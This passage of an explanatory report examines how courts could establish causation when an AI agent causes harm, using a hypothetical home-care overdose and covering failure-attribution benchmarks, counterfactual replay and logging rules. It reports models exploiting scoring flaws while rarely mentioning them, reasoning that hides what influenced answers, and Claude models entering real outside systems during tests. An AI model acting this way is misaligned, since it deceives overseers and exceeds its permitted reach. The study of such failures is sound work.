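A log can also mislead when every message in it is authentic. In 600 further incidents, an attacker with a valid key arranged events so that a participant who had followed every rule became a genuine cause of the harm. *Audita* avoided blaming that participant only because it requires proof of both causation and a breach of duty.

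The home-care patient can't expect the company to have used either system, but other companies may hold independent copies of part of the run. The pharmacy should have the order it received, and the model supplier may briefly keep the text its model received and produced. If the deployer's log shows a dose of 5 mg and the pharmacy received an order for 50 mg, either the log is wrong or something went wrong after the draft. A careful deployer also has a reason to send fingerprints to a witness, because without them it can't easily refute an accusation that it edited the log.

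### Why the model's written reasoning is not proof

The log may include reasoning that the model wrote before it acted, such as "The guidance recommends 50 mg, so I will order 50 mg." This reasoning may omit something that influenced the model. For example, the model might have written the same sentence if a typing error in the patient's record had led it to that dose.

A model's stated reasoning is "faithful" if it reflects what influenced the answer. Researchers test this by planting an influence and checking whether the model mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic's researchers asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note giving the supposed answer. When the hint changed the model's answer to the hinted one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

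The same researchers trained models in six settings where a flaw in the scoring let them earn points for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

Written reasoning looked more reliable in other experiments. The evaluation group METR repeated the hint test in 2025 with hints that were hard to decode, and the models almost always wrote out the decoding in their reasoning. Arcuschin and others (2025) used no planted hints. They asked pairs of opposite questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, and checked whether models justified the same answer to both. GPT-4o-mini did this systematically for 13% of the pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when allowed to reason at length, did so for only 0.04%.

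Written reasoning therefore seems more reliable when the model needs it to do the task. If the home-care agent had to calculate a dose from the patient's weight, its written calculation would probably show where the decimal point moved. The agent can copy a number from a page without writing out any steps, so its reasoning is weaker evidence of which source it copied.

Two experiments from 2026 show other ways a model's words can leave something out. One took wrong claims from models' own reasoning about maths and logic and presented them, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. The models explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often than when the claims were part of their own reasoning (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026, *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*). If the home-care agent wrote down no doubts about its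 own draft, that would not show that the dose looked plausible.

The other experiment compared models' answers with their internal activity. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether small models could read the transcript of a failed run and identify the step that caused the failure. One of them, Qwen 7B, was right in 11% to 14% of the short runs, depending on the prompt. A simple statistical tool that read the model's internal activity found the right step in 48% of them. The tool had the advantage of learning from labelled examples, but the result suggests that the model contained useful information that was missing from its answers.

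Sardianos and colleagues would keep an agent's reasoning in the record but never treat it as evidence of a cause. A court need not be that strict. The reasoning can suggest what to test, and it may be good evidence of a calculation error. But if it is the patient's only evidence that the page caused the overdose, the company can reasonably object that a model's stated reasoning often omits what influenced its output.

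### Can an expert or a model find the faulty step?

Failure attribution means identifying the step or component that caused a run to fail. Researchers usually test it by giving a failed run's transcript to an AI model, called a judge, and comparing its answer with the labeled cause. The Who&When benchmark introduced this test in 2025 with 184 failed runs. The best method for identifying the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, but the best result for identifying the exact step was only 14.2%.

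Newer models do better. Zheng and colleagues tested five commercial models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on the same benchmark. On the long runs, which average 29 steps, the models named the right agent 57% to 82% of the time but the right step only 25% to 39% of the time. These percentages are all multiples of 1/28, so the researchers probably used only 28 long runs.

In the original benchmark, human annotators had to decide which step was at fault, and they could be wrong. *Who&When Pro* (2026) avoids this problem by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then inserting a mistake, which produced 12,326 failed runs with a known faulty step. *RECAST* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 1,251 of the text-based runs. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested six leading models on scientific and software tasks.

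| Failed runs | Judge | Exact step named |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Best method in 2025 | 14% |
| Who&When, short runs | Five commercial models in 2026 | 43% to 52% |
| Who&When, long runs | The same five models | 25% to 39% |
| *Who&When Pro*, text | GPT-5.6 Luna, reading the whole run at once | 33% |
| *Who&When Pro*, text | GPT-5.6 Luna, reading one step at a time | 64% |
| Short scientific tasks | Best of six models | 63% |
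| Long software tasks | Best of six models | 27% |

On the software tasks, GPT-5.5 as judge named the exact step in 22% of runs and came within three steps in 49%. *VERSE* (2026) found that reading a transcript identifies the kind of failure much more reliably than the step. But three steps is half of the home-care run, so an error of that size could confuse the publisher's outdated page with the deployer's failed check.

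Some of the higher scores may also overstate how well the methods work. On *Who&When Pro*, picking a step at random is right 26% of the time, so 33% is a small improvement. Jin and colleagues trained their own method on similar runs and reached 91%, but on the original *Who&When*, where they had to train it on different data, it reached only 45% on the short runs and 33% on the long ones.

One explanation is that planting an error leaves traces. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found such traces in *Who&When Pro*. In one group of runs, the agent wrote no reasoning after the planted error. Picking the last step with reasoning therefore found the error 99.7% of the time, but real accidents do not mark the faulty step this way.

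A failure may also have no single faulty step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) looked for steps that replay could confirm as decisive. It found such a step in only 11.1% of failures on τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents. Across benchmarks, the share ranged from 0% to 87.4%. Where few failures had a decisive step, the step labelled decisive was almost always the one where the agent gave up, so a judge could score well by always naming the last step.

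### What happens when judges face a better test

In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted coding agents from many points in each failed run and measured how the chance of success changed, rather than relying on labels. They then checked whether that chance fell at the steps that four OpenAI models had flagged as the cause of the failure.

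The judges gave 188 answers about 47 failed runs by the main agent, but correctly identified the step with the largest drop in the chance of success in only 7. At 64 of the 95 blamed steps that the researchers tested, the chance of success did not fall. The judges tended to blame the step where a mistake became visible, such as a bad edit, but the agent had often adopted the wrong idea earlier, while reading. In the home-care run, a judge might similarly blame the draft order when the choice of page did the damage.

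This result is partly due to the question, which asks for a single step. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success declined gradually, so no single step accounted for most of the loss. Even the restart method found the exact step in only 28% of simulated repeats.

The judges also disagreed with one another. The two most similar judges from different generations, GPT-5.5 and o3, gave the same answer in 21 of 57 cases, and all three generations agreed in only 3. Two closely related GPT-6 models agreed in 52 of the 57. An expert who presents agreement between two such closely related models as independent confirmation would mislead the court.

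The GPT-6 judges also found a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs by one agent and in all 10 by another, which is more worrying for a defendant. Du and Chen's judges, which were older models, blamed someone in all 300 simulated accidents that nobody had caused, even though the prompt allowed them to answer "NONE". But in Shen and colleagues' study, a human engineer found a mistake in only 1 of 10 successful runs, and Claude Opus 5.5, working under the same rules as the human, found none. An expert who uses an AI judge should mix successful runs with the disputed one and report how many the judge wrongly faults.

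*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) gives more reason for optimism. The researchers collected 62 failures by agents doing back-office work for a simulated retailer. Each of 13 models read every failed run and, in each, chose one step and proposed one replacement action. The researchers then restarted the run from that point with and without the replacement and compared the results.

The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51 percentage points, so its reading of the transcript often led to a repair that worked. None of the differences between the 13 models was statistically significant, and there were 5 failures that no model could repair.

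A successful repair does not always identify the only cause. In one run, the agent had sent a customer an incomplete email about compensation. Nine models rewrote the email at step 43, after which the agent succeeded in four or five of five attempts, up from one. Two others made the agent look up an order at step 34, which raised its success from none to three in five. Both corrections helped, so each step is arguably a cause. A benchmark with one correct answer per run cannot reflect this, although in law a harm can have several but-for causes.

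Knowing that the run failed also helped some models. GPT-6.1 Sol gained 45 points when it reviewed failed runs afterwards, but only 31 when it followed the same runs without knowing how they would end. A court deciding whether the home-care company was negligent should consider that a mistake that seems obvious in the log may have been hard to notice at the time.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp explain that even a careful reader can fail to find the cause, because a transcript shows which things happened together but not which of them made a difference. In a set of tests that tried to trick agents into unsafe actions, 84.9% of the successful attacks arrived in responses from online services. But 84.6% of the test tasks used that route, so the figure mostly reflects how the tests were designed and is little evidence that agents trust such responses too much. Similarly, finding that most of the home-care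 agent's wrong orders followed a web search would prove little if most of its correct orders did too.

*Audita* shows that securing a log does not solve the problem of finding the cause by reading it. A reduced version of the Audita system performed about as well as ordinary judges on Who&When's transcripts, which nobody can re-run. The system outperformed them only when it could test what would have happened otherwise.

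The home-care log is easier to read than most of these transcripts because it has six steps and an engineer can search for the tenfold dose. From the log alone, the engineer can find where the wrong figure first appeared and see that the check returned "passed". The log cannot show whether the agent would have ordered the right dose if the page had been current. If the patient's record contained the same wrong figure, the log also cannot show whether the model relied on the page at all. Answering the but-for question would then require evidence of how the agent behaves under different conditions, for example from re-running it.

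### Would a court admit the analysis?

The log should be fairly easy to use in an American federal court. Since 2017, the Federal Rules of Evidence have allowed a qualified person to certify a machine-generated record in writing instead of testifying about its origin. The same person can certify a copy by comparing its hash with the original's. The other side can still argue that the log is incomplete or wrong.

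An expert's opinion about what caused the overdose faces a stricter test. Under Rule 702, the party offering it must show that it is more likely than not the product of reliable methods, reliably applied to the facts. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court listed factors that help a judge decide whether a method is reliable. They need not all be met:

| *Daubert* factor | An AI judge that names the faulty step |
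|---|---|
| Can anyone test the method? | Yes, and researchers have |
| Has it undergone peer review and publication? | Partly, but many results are only months old |
| What is its error rate? | Often more than 50% for the exact step in a long run |
| Do standards control its use? | No, and changing how the judge reads the run can nearly double its score |
| Do experts in the field generally accept it? | No, they dispute even what the labels measure |

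On this evidence, a court should not admit a model's choice of step, by itself, as proof of causation. There is a much stronger case for admitting the opinion of an engineer who uses a model to find relevant log entries and then checks them against the page and the settings of the dose check, because that opinion does not depend on the model being right.

A party might try to avoid Rule 702 by giving the jury a model's report without calling an expert. Proposed Rule 707 would prevent this by applying Rule 702's reliability requirements to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert, if those requirements would apply to the same evidence from an expert. The proposal exempts simple scientific instruments. The federal judiciary took comments on it from August 2025 to February 2026. It is not in force, and under the usual timetable it could not take effect before December 2027. The rule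 would probably affect an AI-written explanation of the overdose more than a plain log, which records events without drawing conclusions.

English civil courts have no direct equivalent of *Daubert*. A judge can refuse permission for expert evidence that the case does not reasonably require, but usually deals with a weak method by giving the evidence little weight. The EU's product liability and AI rules leave admissibility to national law.

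English law presumes that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. The Post Office scandal showed how dangerous this presumption can be. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, after the Horizon accounting system showed money missing from their branches. The accused often could not prove that the software was at fault, because the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held the error records. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

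The home-care patient could face the same difficulty if the company's log shows that the dose check "passed" the order. The company might rely on the presumption to argue that the check was working, and the patient would then need evidence that it wasn't. The tenfold dose is such evidence if the company designed the check to catch overdoses.

The presumption that a computer was working properly should not help the company defend the model's decision. A computer can work as its makers intended while the model on it chooses a dangerous dose, so proof that the machine was running properly does not show that the order was safe. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change how courts treat computer evidence in criminal cases. A resulting reform might leave the presumption in place for a civil claim like the patient's.

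## Finding the cause by re-running the agent

An engineer can restart the home-care agent from a point before it read the outdated page and give it the current page instead, to see what it would have ordered. Researchers call this counterfactual replay, which means re-running an agent from a recorded point with one thing changed to see whether the outcome changes.

### How a replay works

In the home-care case, an expert would take five steps:

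1. Restore what the agent had just before the page arrived, including its instructions, the patient's record and the state of its tools.
2. Give it the current page and change nothing else.
3. Let it continue until it places an order, and repeat this many times, because the model's choices are partly random.
4. Restore the same point again, leave the outdated page in place, and run the agent equally often.
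5. Compare how often each group of runs ends in a tenfold dose.

The fourth step is a control, which Canale and Soulis call a placebo. Without it, an expert could mistake luck for a successful correction. When Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs at a random step and repeated the agent's own action, the agent still succeeded 27.7% of the time. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) found a lower rate on long web tasks, where up to three plain reruns fixed 6.90% of 536 failures. Having a second agent criticise the failed attempt fixed only 3.73%, so those successes were weak evidence that the criticism had found the cause.

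A control can also show that a proposed correction made the agent perform worse. In Canale and Soulis's study, one model proposed a different refund. The agent failed all five attempts with that refund but succeeded in three of five with the original.

Five attempts are too few for a court, because a single run changes the rate by 20 percentage points. If the overdose rates were 30% with the outdated page and 10% with a current one, 100 runs with each page would measure the 20-point difference to within about 11 points. The expert could then use the two rates in Tian and Pearl's formula for the probability that the page made the difference.

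Rare mistakes are harder to study. If the model misreads a page once in 10,000 attempts, there is a 90% chance that 1,000 reruns will not reproduce the mistake. Canale and Soulis avoided this problem by keeping only failures that recurred reliably, so their results are of little use for understanding rare ones. The expert can still test what happened after a rare mistake by starting the replay with the tenfold dose already in the draft. The model then does not have to make the mistake again, and the expert can see whether a working check would have stopped the order.

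### Causal Agent Replay

An expert has to decide what to change. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes five kinds of change, which would help to answer different questions in the home-care case:

| Change | Home-care example | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw the agent's decision | Let the model draft the order again from the same page | Was the wrong dose a chance result? |
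| Force an action | Make the agent draft the right dose | Would later steps have gone wrong anyway? |
| Replace what a tool returned | Swap the outdated page for a current one | Did the page make a difference? |
| Edit the history | Correct a typing error in the patient's record | Did the record make a difference? |
| Switch the model from that step onward | Use another supplier's model | Would a different model have avoided the mistake? |

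Shah mainly uses the redraw to look for the step that caused a failure. The software redraws one step, lets the agent redo every later decision, and measures how often the failure still occurs.

Redrawing an early step also redraws every later step, so an irrelevant early step can look as important as a later one that matters. Suppose the overdose recurs in only 40% of runs when the expert redraws the agent's choice of web page. It will also recur in about 40% of runs when the expert redraws an irrelevant earlier step, such as the wording of a greeting, because the agent then chooses a page again.

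Shah's solution is to pick the latest step at which redrawing still makes a statistically clear difference. If redrawing the draft lowers the overdose rate to 70% and redrawing anything later leaves it at 100%, Shah would pick the draft. Shah calls this step the "point of commitment", because after it the agent can no longer avoid the outcome by deciding again.

The answer can depend on how many times the expert reruns the agent. Suppose redrawing the final order would prevent 2% of overdoses. Twenty reruns would probably show no effect, so the rule would pick the draft. With 2,000 reruns, the effect would be clear and the rule would pick the order. Before they start, opposing experts should agree on the number of runs and the smallest effect that matters.

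Testing one step at a time also works badly when two errors act together. Shah therefore uses Shapley values, which average each step's effect over every possible order. In a synthetic test, harm occurred only if two particular steps both went wrong. Shah's formula for the total effect implies that each step went wrong 30% of the time when redrawn:

- If the software redraws both steps, harm occurs in 9% of runs (0.3 × 0.3).
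- If it keeps one recorded mistake and redraws the other step, harm occurs in 30%.
- If it keeps both mistakes, harm always occurs.

Adding one mistake therefore raises the harm rate by 21 points when the other is absent and by 70 points when the other is present, an average of 45.5 points, or 0.455. Shah's software estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps, and about zero for an irrelevant third step.

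These values add up to the total effect, but they are an incomplete basis for a court to divide damages because they measure only each step's effect on the harm rate, not whether anyone had a duty to prevent the mistake. They also cover only the steps that the expert chose to vary. *CausalLoss-Fin* (2026) points out that several replay methods change the agent's steps but cannot test faults in the infrastructure. If the home-care check failed because a server was down, such a method would not identify the server as a cause.

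### Mahale's four-step chain

Mahale shows how much depends on what happens to the randomness in later steps. The demonstration uses an artificial chain of four steps, each of which picks 0 or 1. We can treat 1 as the harmful choice:

- An irrelevant step picks 0 or 1 with equal probability.
- A retrieval step does the same.
- Another irrelevant step does the same.
- A tool call copies the retrieval's choice 90% of the time and makes the opposite choice 10% of the time.

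The harm equals half the retrieval's value plus half the tool call's value. In the recorded run, the retrieval's value was 1 and the tool call copied it, so the harm was 1.

Suppose the expert redraws one step and re-randomises everything after it, as Shah's software does. Redrawing the retrieval makes 0 and 1 equally likely, so the average harm falls to 0.5. The retrieval's score is the change from the recorded run, 0.5 − 1 = −0.50. Redrawing the irrelevant step before it gives the same score, because that redraws the retrieval too.

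If the expert instead redraws the second irrelevant step, the retrieval stays at 1 and the tool call is redrawn. It comes out as 1 in 90% of runs, so the average harm is 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.9) = 0.95, and the score is −0.05. Redrawing only the tool call gives the same score.

Mahale's alternative is to redraw one step but reuse the original random draws for all later steps. Irrelevant steps then score zero, because redrawing them doesn't change the harm. For the retrieval, half the redraws give 1, and the harm stays at 1. The other half give 0, and the harm is 0 because the tool call's original draw made it copy the retrieval. The average harm is again 0.5, and the score is −0.50.

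The table also splits the fixed-randomness score into a direct effect, measured by holding all later choices at their recorded values, and an effect that passes through later steps.

| Step | Later steps re-randomised | Original randomness held fixed | Direct effect | Effect through later steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant step | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval (decisive) | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
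| Irrelevant step | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

Mahale proves that when steps are re-randomised, the first irrelevant step and the retrieval get the same score on every run of this chain. Rerunning the agent more times would only give a more precise estimate of the same misleading score.

Direct and indirect effects can oppose each other. For example, a web page with an absurdly high dose might make the agent's draft worse but also make a working check more likely to stop it. In one of Mahale's examples, the part of the effect that passes through later steps is 133% of the total, so an expert should not present it as a percentage share of the cause.

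### When the decisive step scores zero

Keeping the original randomness has a weakness too. In about one run in ten, the tool call makes the opposite choice to the retrieval. Suppose the retrieval picked 1 and the tool call picked 0:

| | Retrieval | Tool call | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded run | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Retrieval changed, original randomness kept | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Retrieval changed, tool call held at its recorded choice | 0 | 0 | 0 |

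When the re-run keeps the original randomness, the tool call still does the opposite of the retrieval. Changing the retrieval removes 0.5 units of harm and the tool call adds them back, so the retrieval scores exactly zero. Re-randomising the later steps also gives a score of zero, because the average harm is then 0.5, the same as in the recorded run.

The two paths cancel exactly only when they have equal weight, which Mahale chose as the worst case. The exact cancellation disappeared at every other weight Mahale tried. Still, nobody knows how often something similar happens in real agents, so an expert who finds a zero effect should not conclude that the step did nothing.

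The bottom row of the table, like the Halpern-Pearl definition, holds some facts at their actual values. Under that definition, the retrieval was a cause of the harm in this run, although it fails the but-for test. However, the bottom row describes an unusual situation. The tool call usually copies the retrieval (in 90% of runs), but in each of the runs considered here it made the opposite choice, and after the change we have to assume that it copied. More generally, Mahale warns that direct effects may depend on combinations of choices the agent would rarely make.

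The measured effect can also be zero because the expert used the wrong kind of change. If a model always copies the dose from the page, redrawing its decision produces the same dose every time and shows no effect. The same is true of an ordinary program that always lets the order through. For such a step, the expert should force a different result instead of redrawing the decision.

### Which step was "the" cause?

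Mahale applied Shah's rule to 60 runs of the four-step chain, and the rule picked the tool call every time. But with the original randomness, the retrieval had the largest effect in 52 of those runs. In the other eight, the retrieval's two effects probably cancelled out.

Mahale does not regard either answer as wrong. Shah's rule identifies the step where the outcome became inevitable, which was the tool call, while Mahale's score identifies the step whose own choice made the most difference, which was usually the retrieval. Defendants could benefit from this disagreement. If one company supplied the search tool and another the ordering software, each could hire an expert who used a sound method to attribute the harm to the other.

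A harm can have several causes, so the judge should ask the experts a narrower question than what "the" cause was, such as whether the overdose would have happened if the page had been current. This avoids much of the difficulty because nobody has to rank the steps. The ranking matters if the court has to divide damages between companies, and each expert should then have to explain which question the chosen method answers.

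The two methods also suit different kinds of proof. Re-randomising the later steps shows how often overdoses happen in similar circumstances. Keeping the original randomness is closer to the but-for test, because it concerns what would have happened on this occasion. That method should appeal to a court that agrees with Wright that statistics alone cannot prove what happened to one patient, but it is much harder to do.

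### Reproducing the model's choices

A model's "temperature" setting controls how much chance affects its choice of words. At zero, the model always picks the most likely next token (a word or part of a word), so the same question should get the same answer every time.

In a test reported in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to one model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City".

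The cause was other people's requests. A server processes many requests together, and the size of the group affects the order in which it adds numbers. Because computers round their results, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. When two words are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the model picks. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the graphics chips can also change a model's answers.

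Engineers can fix the problem by making the order of additions independent of the group size. With this fix, all 1,000 answers were identical, but a separate speed test took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reduced the average slowdown to about 34%, and its system can also reproduce answers at temperatures above zero. But the fix has to be in place before the accident. If the home-care agent's model supplier used an ordinary server, nobody can now recreate the mix of requests the server was handling when the agent drafted the order.

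Pakhomov and Nijkamp compared a model they ran themselves with one hosted by another company. Their own model reproduced all 34 of its recorded answers. The hosted model reproduced none of the four they could compare, even though they sent identical requests with the same seed, a number that starts a computer's sequence of random numbers. Four is a very small sample, but most companies use hosted models, which suppliers can change or withdraw.

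Mahale's method reuses the original random draws, but even on a perfectly reproducible server, it is unclear what counts as the same draw once the page has changed. One can picture the model's possible next words laid along a ruler, each with a length equal to its probability. The model picks the word at a random position, say 0.63. A different page changes the lengths, so position 0.63 may now fall on another word even if the original word is just as likely as before.

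Mahale simulated this with 32 possible words and two sets of probabilities that overlapped by 82%. Reusing the same position gave the same word 41% of the time. Another method, designed to make the two choices agree as often as possible, gave the same word 82% of the time. With 100,000 words, closer to the vocabulary of a real model, reusing the position gave the same word less than 1% of the time in the worst case, while the other method stayed at 82%.

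Two experts could therefore both claim to have kept the original randomness and still get different runs. Mahale recommends the method with more agreement, which is sensible if the aim is to change as little as possible. But the facts of the accident don't show which method gives what would have happened, so a careful expert would report whether the conclusion holds under both.

An expert can still compare overdose rates over many runs, since that does not require reproducing the original run word for word. But the difficulty of reproducing that run weakens any claim about exactly what the agent would have done for this patient.

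### Restoring the agent's surroundings

A replay also has to restore the files, databases and tools around the model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested whether a saved copy, or snapshot, is enough. They used 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random. A fixed script chose each action instead of a language model, so any difference between two runs had to come from the environment.

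They restored each snapshot and compared what followed with the original run. Although the snapshots had identical digital fingerprints, the restored runs diverged from the original in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

The snapshots did not record the original run's position in its sequence of random numbers. Each restored run restarted the sequence, so different tool calls failed than in the original. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved that position, all 24 restored runs matched the original.

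An expert could easily miss this kind of error. Five copies of each snapshot agreed with one another in every state because they all started from the same wrong position, so comparing them would have suggested that the replay was accurate. Only a comparison with the original run could show that it was not.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want researchers to publish a "replay certificate", a measurement of how often restored runs match the original when nobody has changed anything. If an expert's unchanged replays of the home-care run often differ from the log, the court has little reason to trust the replays in which the expert changed something. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no earlier replay method that reported such a certificate. Shah's software can measure how often replayed actions match, but Shah published no figure.

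How accurate a re-run must be depends on the question. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's test, the final result was the same in every state despite the divergences, because the script retried failed tools until they worked. In the home-care case, repeating a web search would be equally harmless if it returned the same page, but a different page could change the outcome.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, found both false alarms and hidden differences when they re-ran the recorded code of 71 failed agent runs in AppWorld, a simulated world of everyday apps. With the declared settings, 42 replays matched the original on printed text, database changes and test results. Resetting the random-number generator before each action raised this to 68. Most of the 26 additional matches had previously differed only in harmless text, such as a login's expiry time, and only four had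 differed in database changes.

In another case, two restored copies passed every check, including a comparison of their databases. Liu and Lu then sent each copy the same password-reset request. The copies returned the same response but stored different data, because their random-number generators were in different positions. Two copies can therefore pass a set of checks and still behave differently afterwards.

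### Tools with real effects

When re-running the home-care agent, an expert has to replace the pharmacy, and any other tool that affects the outside world, with something safe so that the test doesn't order more overdoses. Shah leaves out real tools of this kind and demonstrates the method with imitations.

The simplest substitute is a recording of what each tool returned. *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) describes software that records an agent's communications and plays them back without an internet connection. All 250 test replays matched the originals. An unchanged replay could help a court see what happened, but it does not show what would have happened otherwise.

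Once the expert changes something, the agent may make a request that has no recorded response. For example, after reading a current page, the home-care agent might search for the patient's kidney function, which it never did in the original run. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) says that an experiment needs an explicit rule for such requests. The expert could stop these runs, but discarding them would bias the results if the agent tends to be more careful in them.

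A simulator could answer new questions, but the result would depend on the simulator. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) warns that simulators and the programs that grade the results can miss the same problems. It recommends confirming any simulated improvement in a limited live trial, but such a trial would be hard to justify when the possible error is an overdose.

Replay software can also use real tools by mistake. An evaluation of *NovaFabric* (2026) found that it replaced the model's answers with recorded ones but sent tool calls to the live environment. In one replay, it tried to connect to a real computer named in the recording. A later version stops the replay by default if a tool call matches nothing in the recording.

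The home-care case is easier than most because the expert can stop each run when the agent tries to place the order. The dose is visible by then, and medical records can prove what such a dose does to a patient. Testing the automated check is even easier if it is an ordinary program, because an engineer can feed the recorded draft into a repaired version and see whether it stops the order. The model's randomness doesn't matter in that test because the model does not have to run.

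### How far the methods have been tested

Shah and Mahale validated their estimators only on artificial chains with a known answer. Such tests are necessary because nobody can check a method against a real accident whose cause is unknown. But they show only that the calculations work when the chain is simple and the expert knows its structure. Mahale planned an experiment to test whether companies' records identify the steps that mattered, but did not run it because no live regulated system was available.

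Other researchers have used real language models, but in benchmarks or simulations. *REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) corrects a suspected error, replays the run and uses the result to revise the diagnosis. On all four of its benchmarks, this located errors more accurately than other methods using the same model. Canale and Soulis used a simulation in which they could restore every state exactly.

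No published test of these estimators appears to involve a deployed agent that had injured someone. The closest real cases are four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, in which its Claude models entered outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. METR is investigating and has access to the transcripts. Replay is well suited to the but-for question of whether a model would have acted the same way without the false statement that it was in a simulation. An investigator could remove that statement and run the model again, using a copy of the outside systems instead of the real ones.

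## What logs and research would have to supply

Much of what a replay needs, such as the page the agent read and the random draws behind its choices, must be recorded before the accident. The appendix to Mahale's *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* lists twelve requirements, R1 to R12, for what companies would have to record about agents that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk. An auditor could check these requirements from the record alone.

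### Mahale's specification

The requirements build up through four levels:

- **L0:** The company has the technical documentation the AI Act requires, and logs as detailed as the provider chooses to make them.
- **L1:** An expert can put the steps of a run in order and see what each one read and produced (R1 to R4).
- **L2:** An expert can change one step and re-run the rest with the original randomness (R5 to R9).
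- **L3:** The findings can withstand challenge by an opponent (R10 to R12).

Mahale considers the move from L1 to L2 the most important because calculating which step changed the outcome is possible only at L2. The AI Act does not require this move.

| Requirement | What the company must record or do | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Number the run and its steps, and note which earlier output each step used | Low |
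| R2 | Label each step as a model call, retrieval, tool call and so on | Low |
| R3 | Keep every step's inputs and outputs, or fingerprints of them with the content still retrievable | Grows with the volume of runs |
| R4 | Define the outcome by a fixed rule that uses no AI model | Low |
| R5 | Record a key that regenerates each random draw | Free at the design stage, impossible to add later |
| R6 | Keep the probabilities of the words the model could have chosen | Highest |
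| R7 | Record the exact model version, server software and chips | Low |
| R8 | State whether it is safe to repeat each tool's action | Low |
| R9 | Save the outside data each tool read, and when | Grows with the volume of runs |
| R10 | Keep the log as long as the technical documentation | A matter of policy |
| R11 | Share a run identifier with the other companies involved, or make one company answerable for the whole run | A matter of policy that no company can settle alone |
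| R12 | Report whether each effect raised or lowered the harm, and how often a calculation was impossible | Low |

Without R1 to R4, nobody could establish where the tenfold dose first appeared. The fixed rule in R4 is easy to write for the home-care agent, since the outcome is an order for ten times the prescribed dose. The rule is harder to write if the alleged harm is a misleading email. If another AI model decided which emails were misleading, its random variation would be mixed up with the agent's.

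R5 to R7 concern randomness and the model version. Without the original random draws, an expert could still compare overdose rates, but could not calculate what would have happened in this patient's run. R5 preserves the draws by deriving each one from the run number, step number and repeat number, so anyone with the key can reproduce it. Nobody can recover unrecorded draws afterwards, which is why Mahale considers R5 the most important requirement to adopt early.

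R6 requires a lot of storage because a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary each time it picks one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, the probabilities for a 500-token draft would take up about 100 megabytes, compared with about two kilobytes for the text itself. Mahale would accept a suitable summary of the probabilities and expects companies to bargain over this requirement. Without it, the results would be less precise but still obtainable. An expert who can reproduce the original run exactly can also recalculate the probabilities, so a company that preserved the model and its server setup might not need to store them.

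Without R8 and R9, an expert could not tell whether a replay ended differently because of the deliberate change or because outside conditions had changed. For example, the pharmacy may have changed its stock list, or the search engine may now rank another page first. R8 would also make the replay software block any real order and record that it did so.

R10 and R11 determine whether the evidence still exists when the patient sues, and whether anyone can match the deployer's log entries with the model supplier's. The Act's ten-year period for technical documentation would then apply to logs too. R12 matters when a step's direct and indirect effects work in opposite directions, because an expert who reported only the sizes of the effects would hide that fact.

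No provider has tried to meet the specification, and Mahale estimated the costs by reasoning, not measurement. Meeting the specification would make a causal finding possible but would not guarantee that the finding is correct.

It also would not show whether anyone could have foreseen the overdose. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing records are too coarse for assigning responsibility, and calls for evidence of what each company knew, or should reasonably have known, before the harm. For the home-care company, that would include test results and earlier complaints, which are not part of any single run.

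### A sample entry

The table shows two invented entries for the step where the home-care agent retrieved the dosing page. The middle column, except for the retention period, follows the default settings in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that gives monitoring tools a common format, and these conventions cover AI models and agents.

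| Detail | Ordinary activity log | Entry that meets the specification |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Run 4821, called by the agent | Run 4821, step 2, using the output of step 1 |
| Type | Retrieval | Retrieval |
| Time | 14:02:07, lasting 1.3 seconds | 14:02:07, lasting 1.3 seconds |
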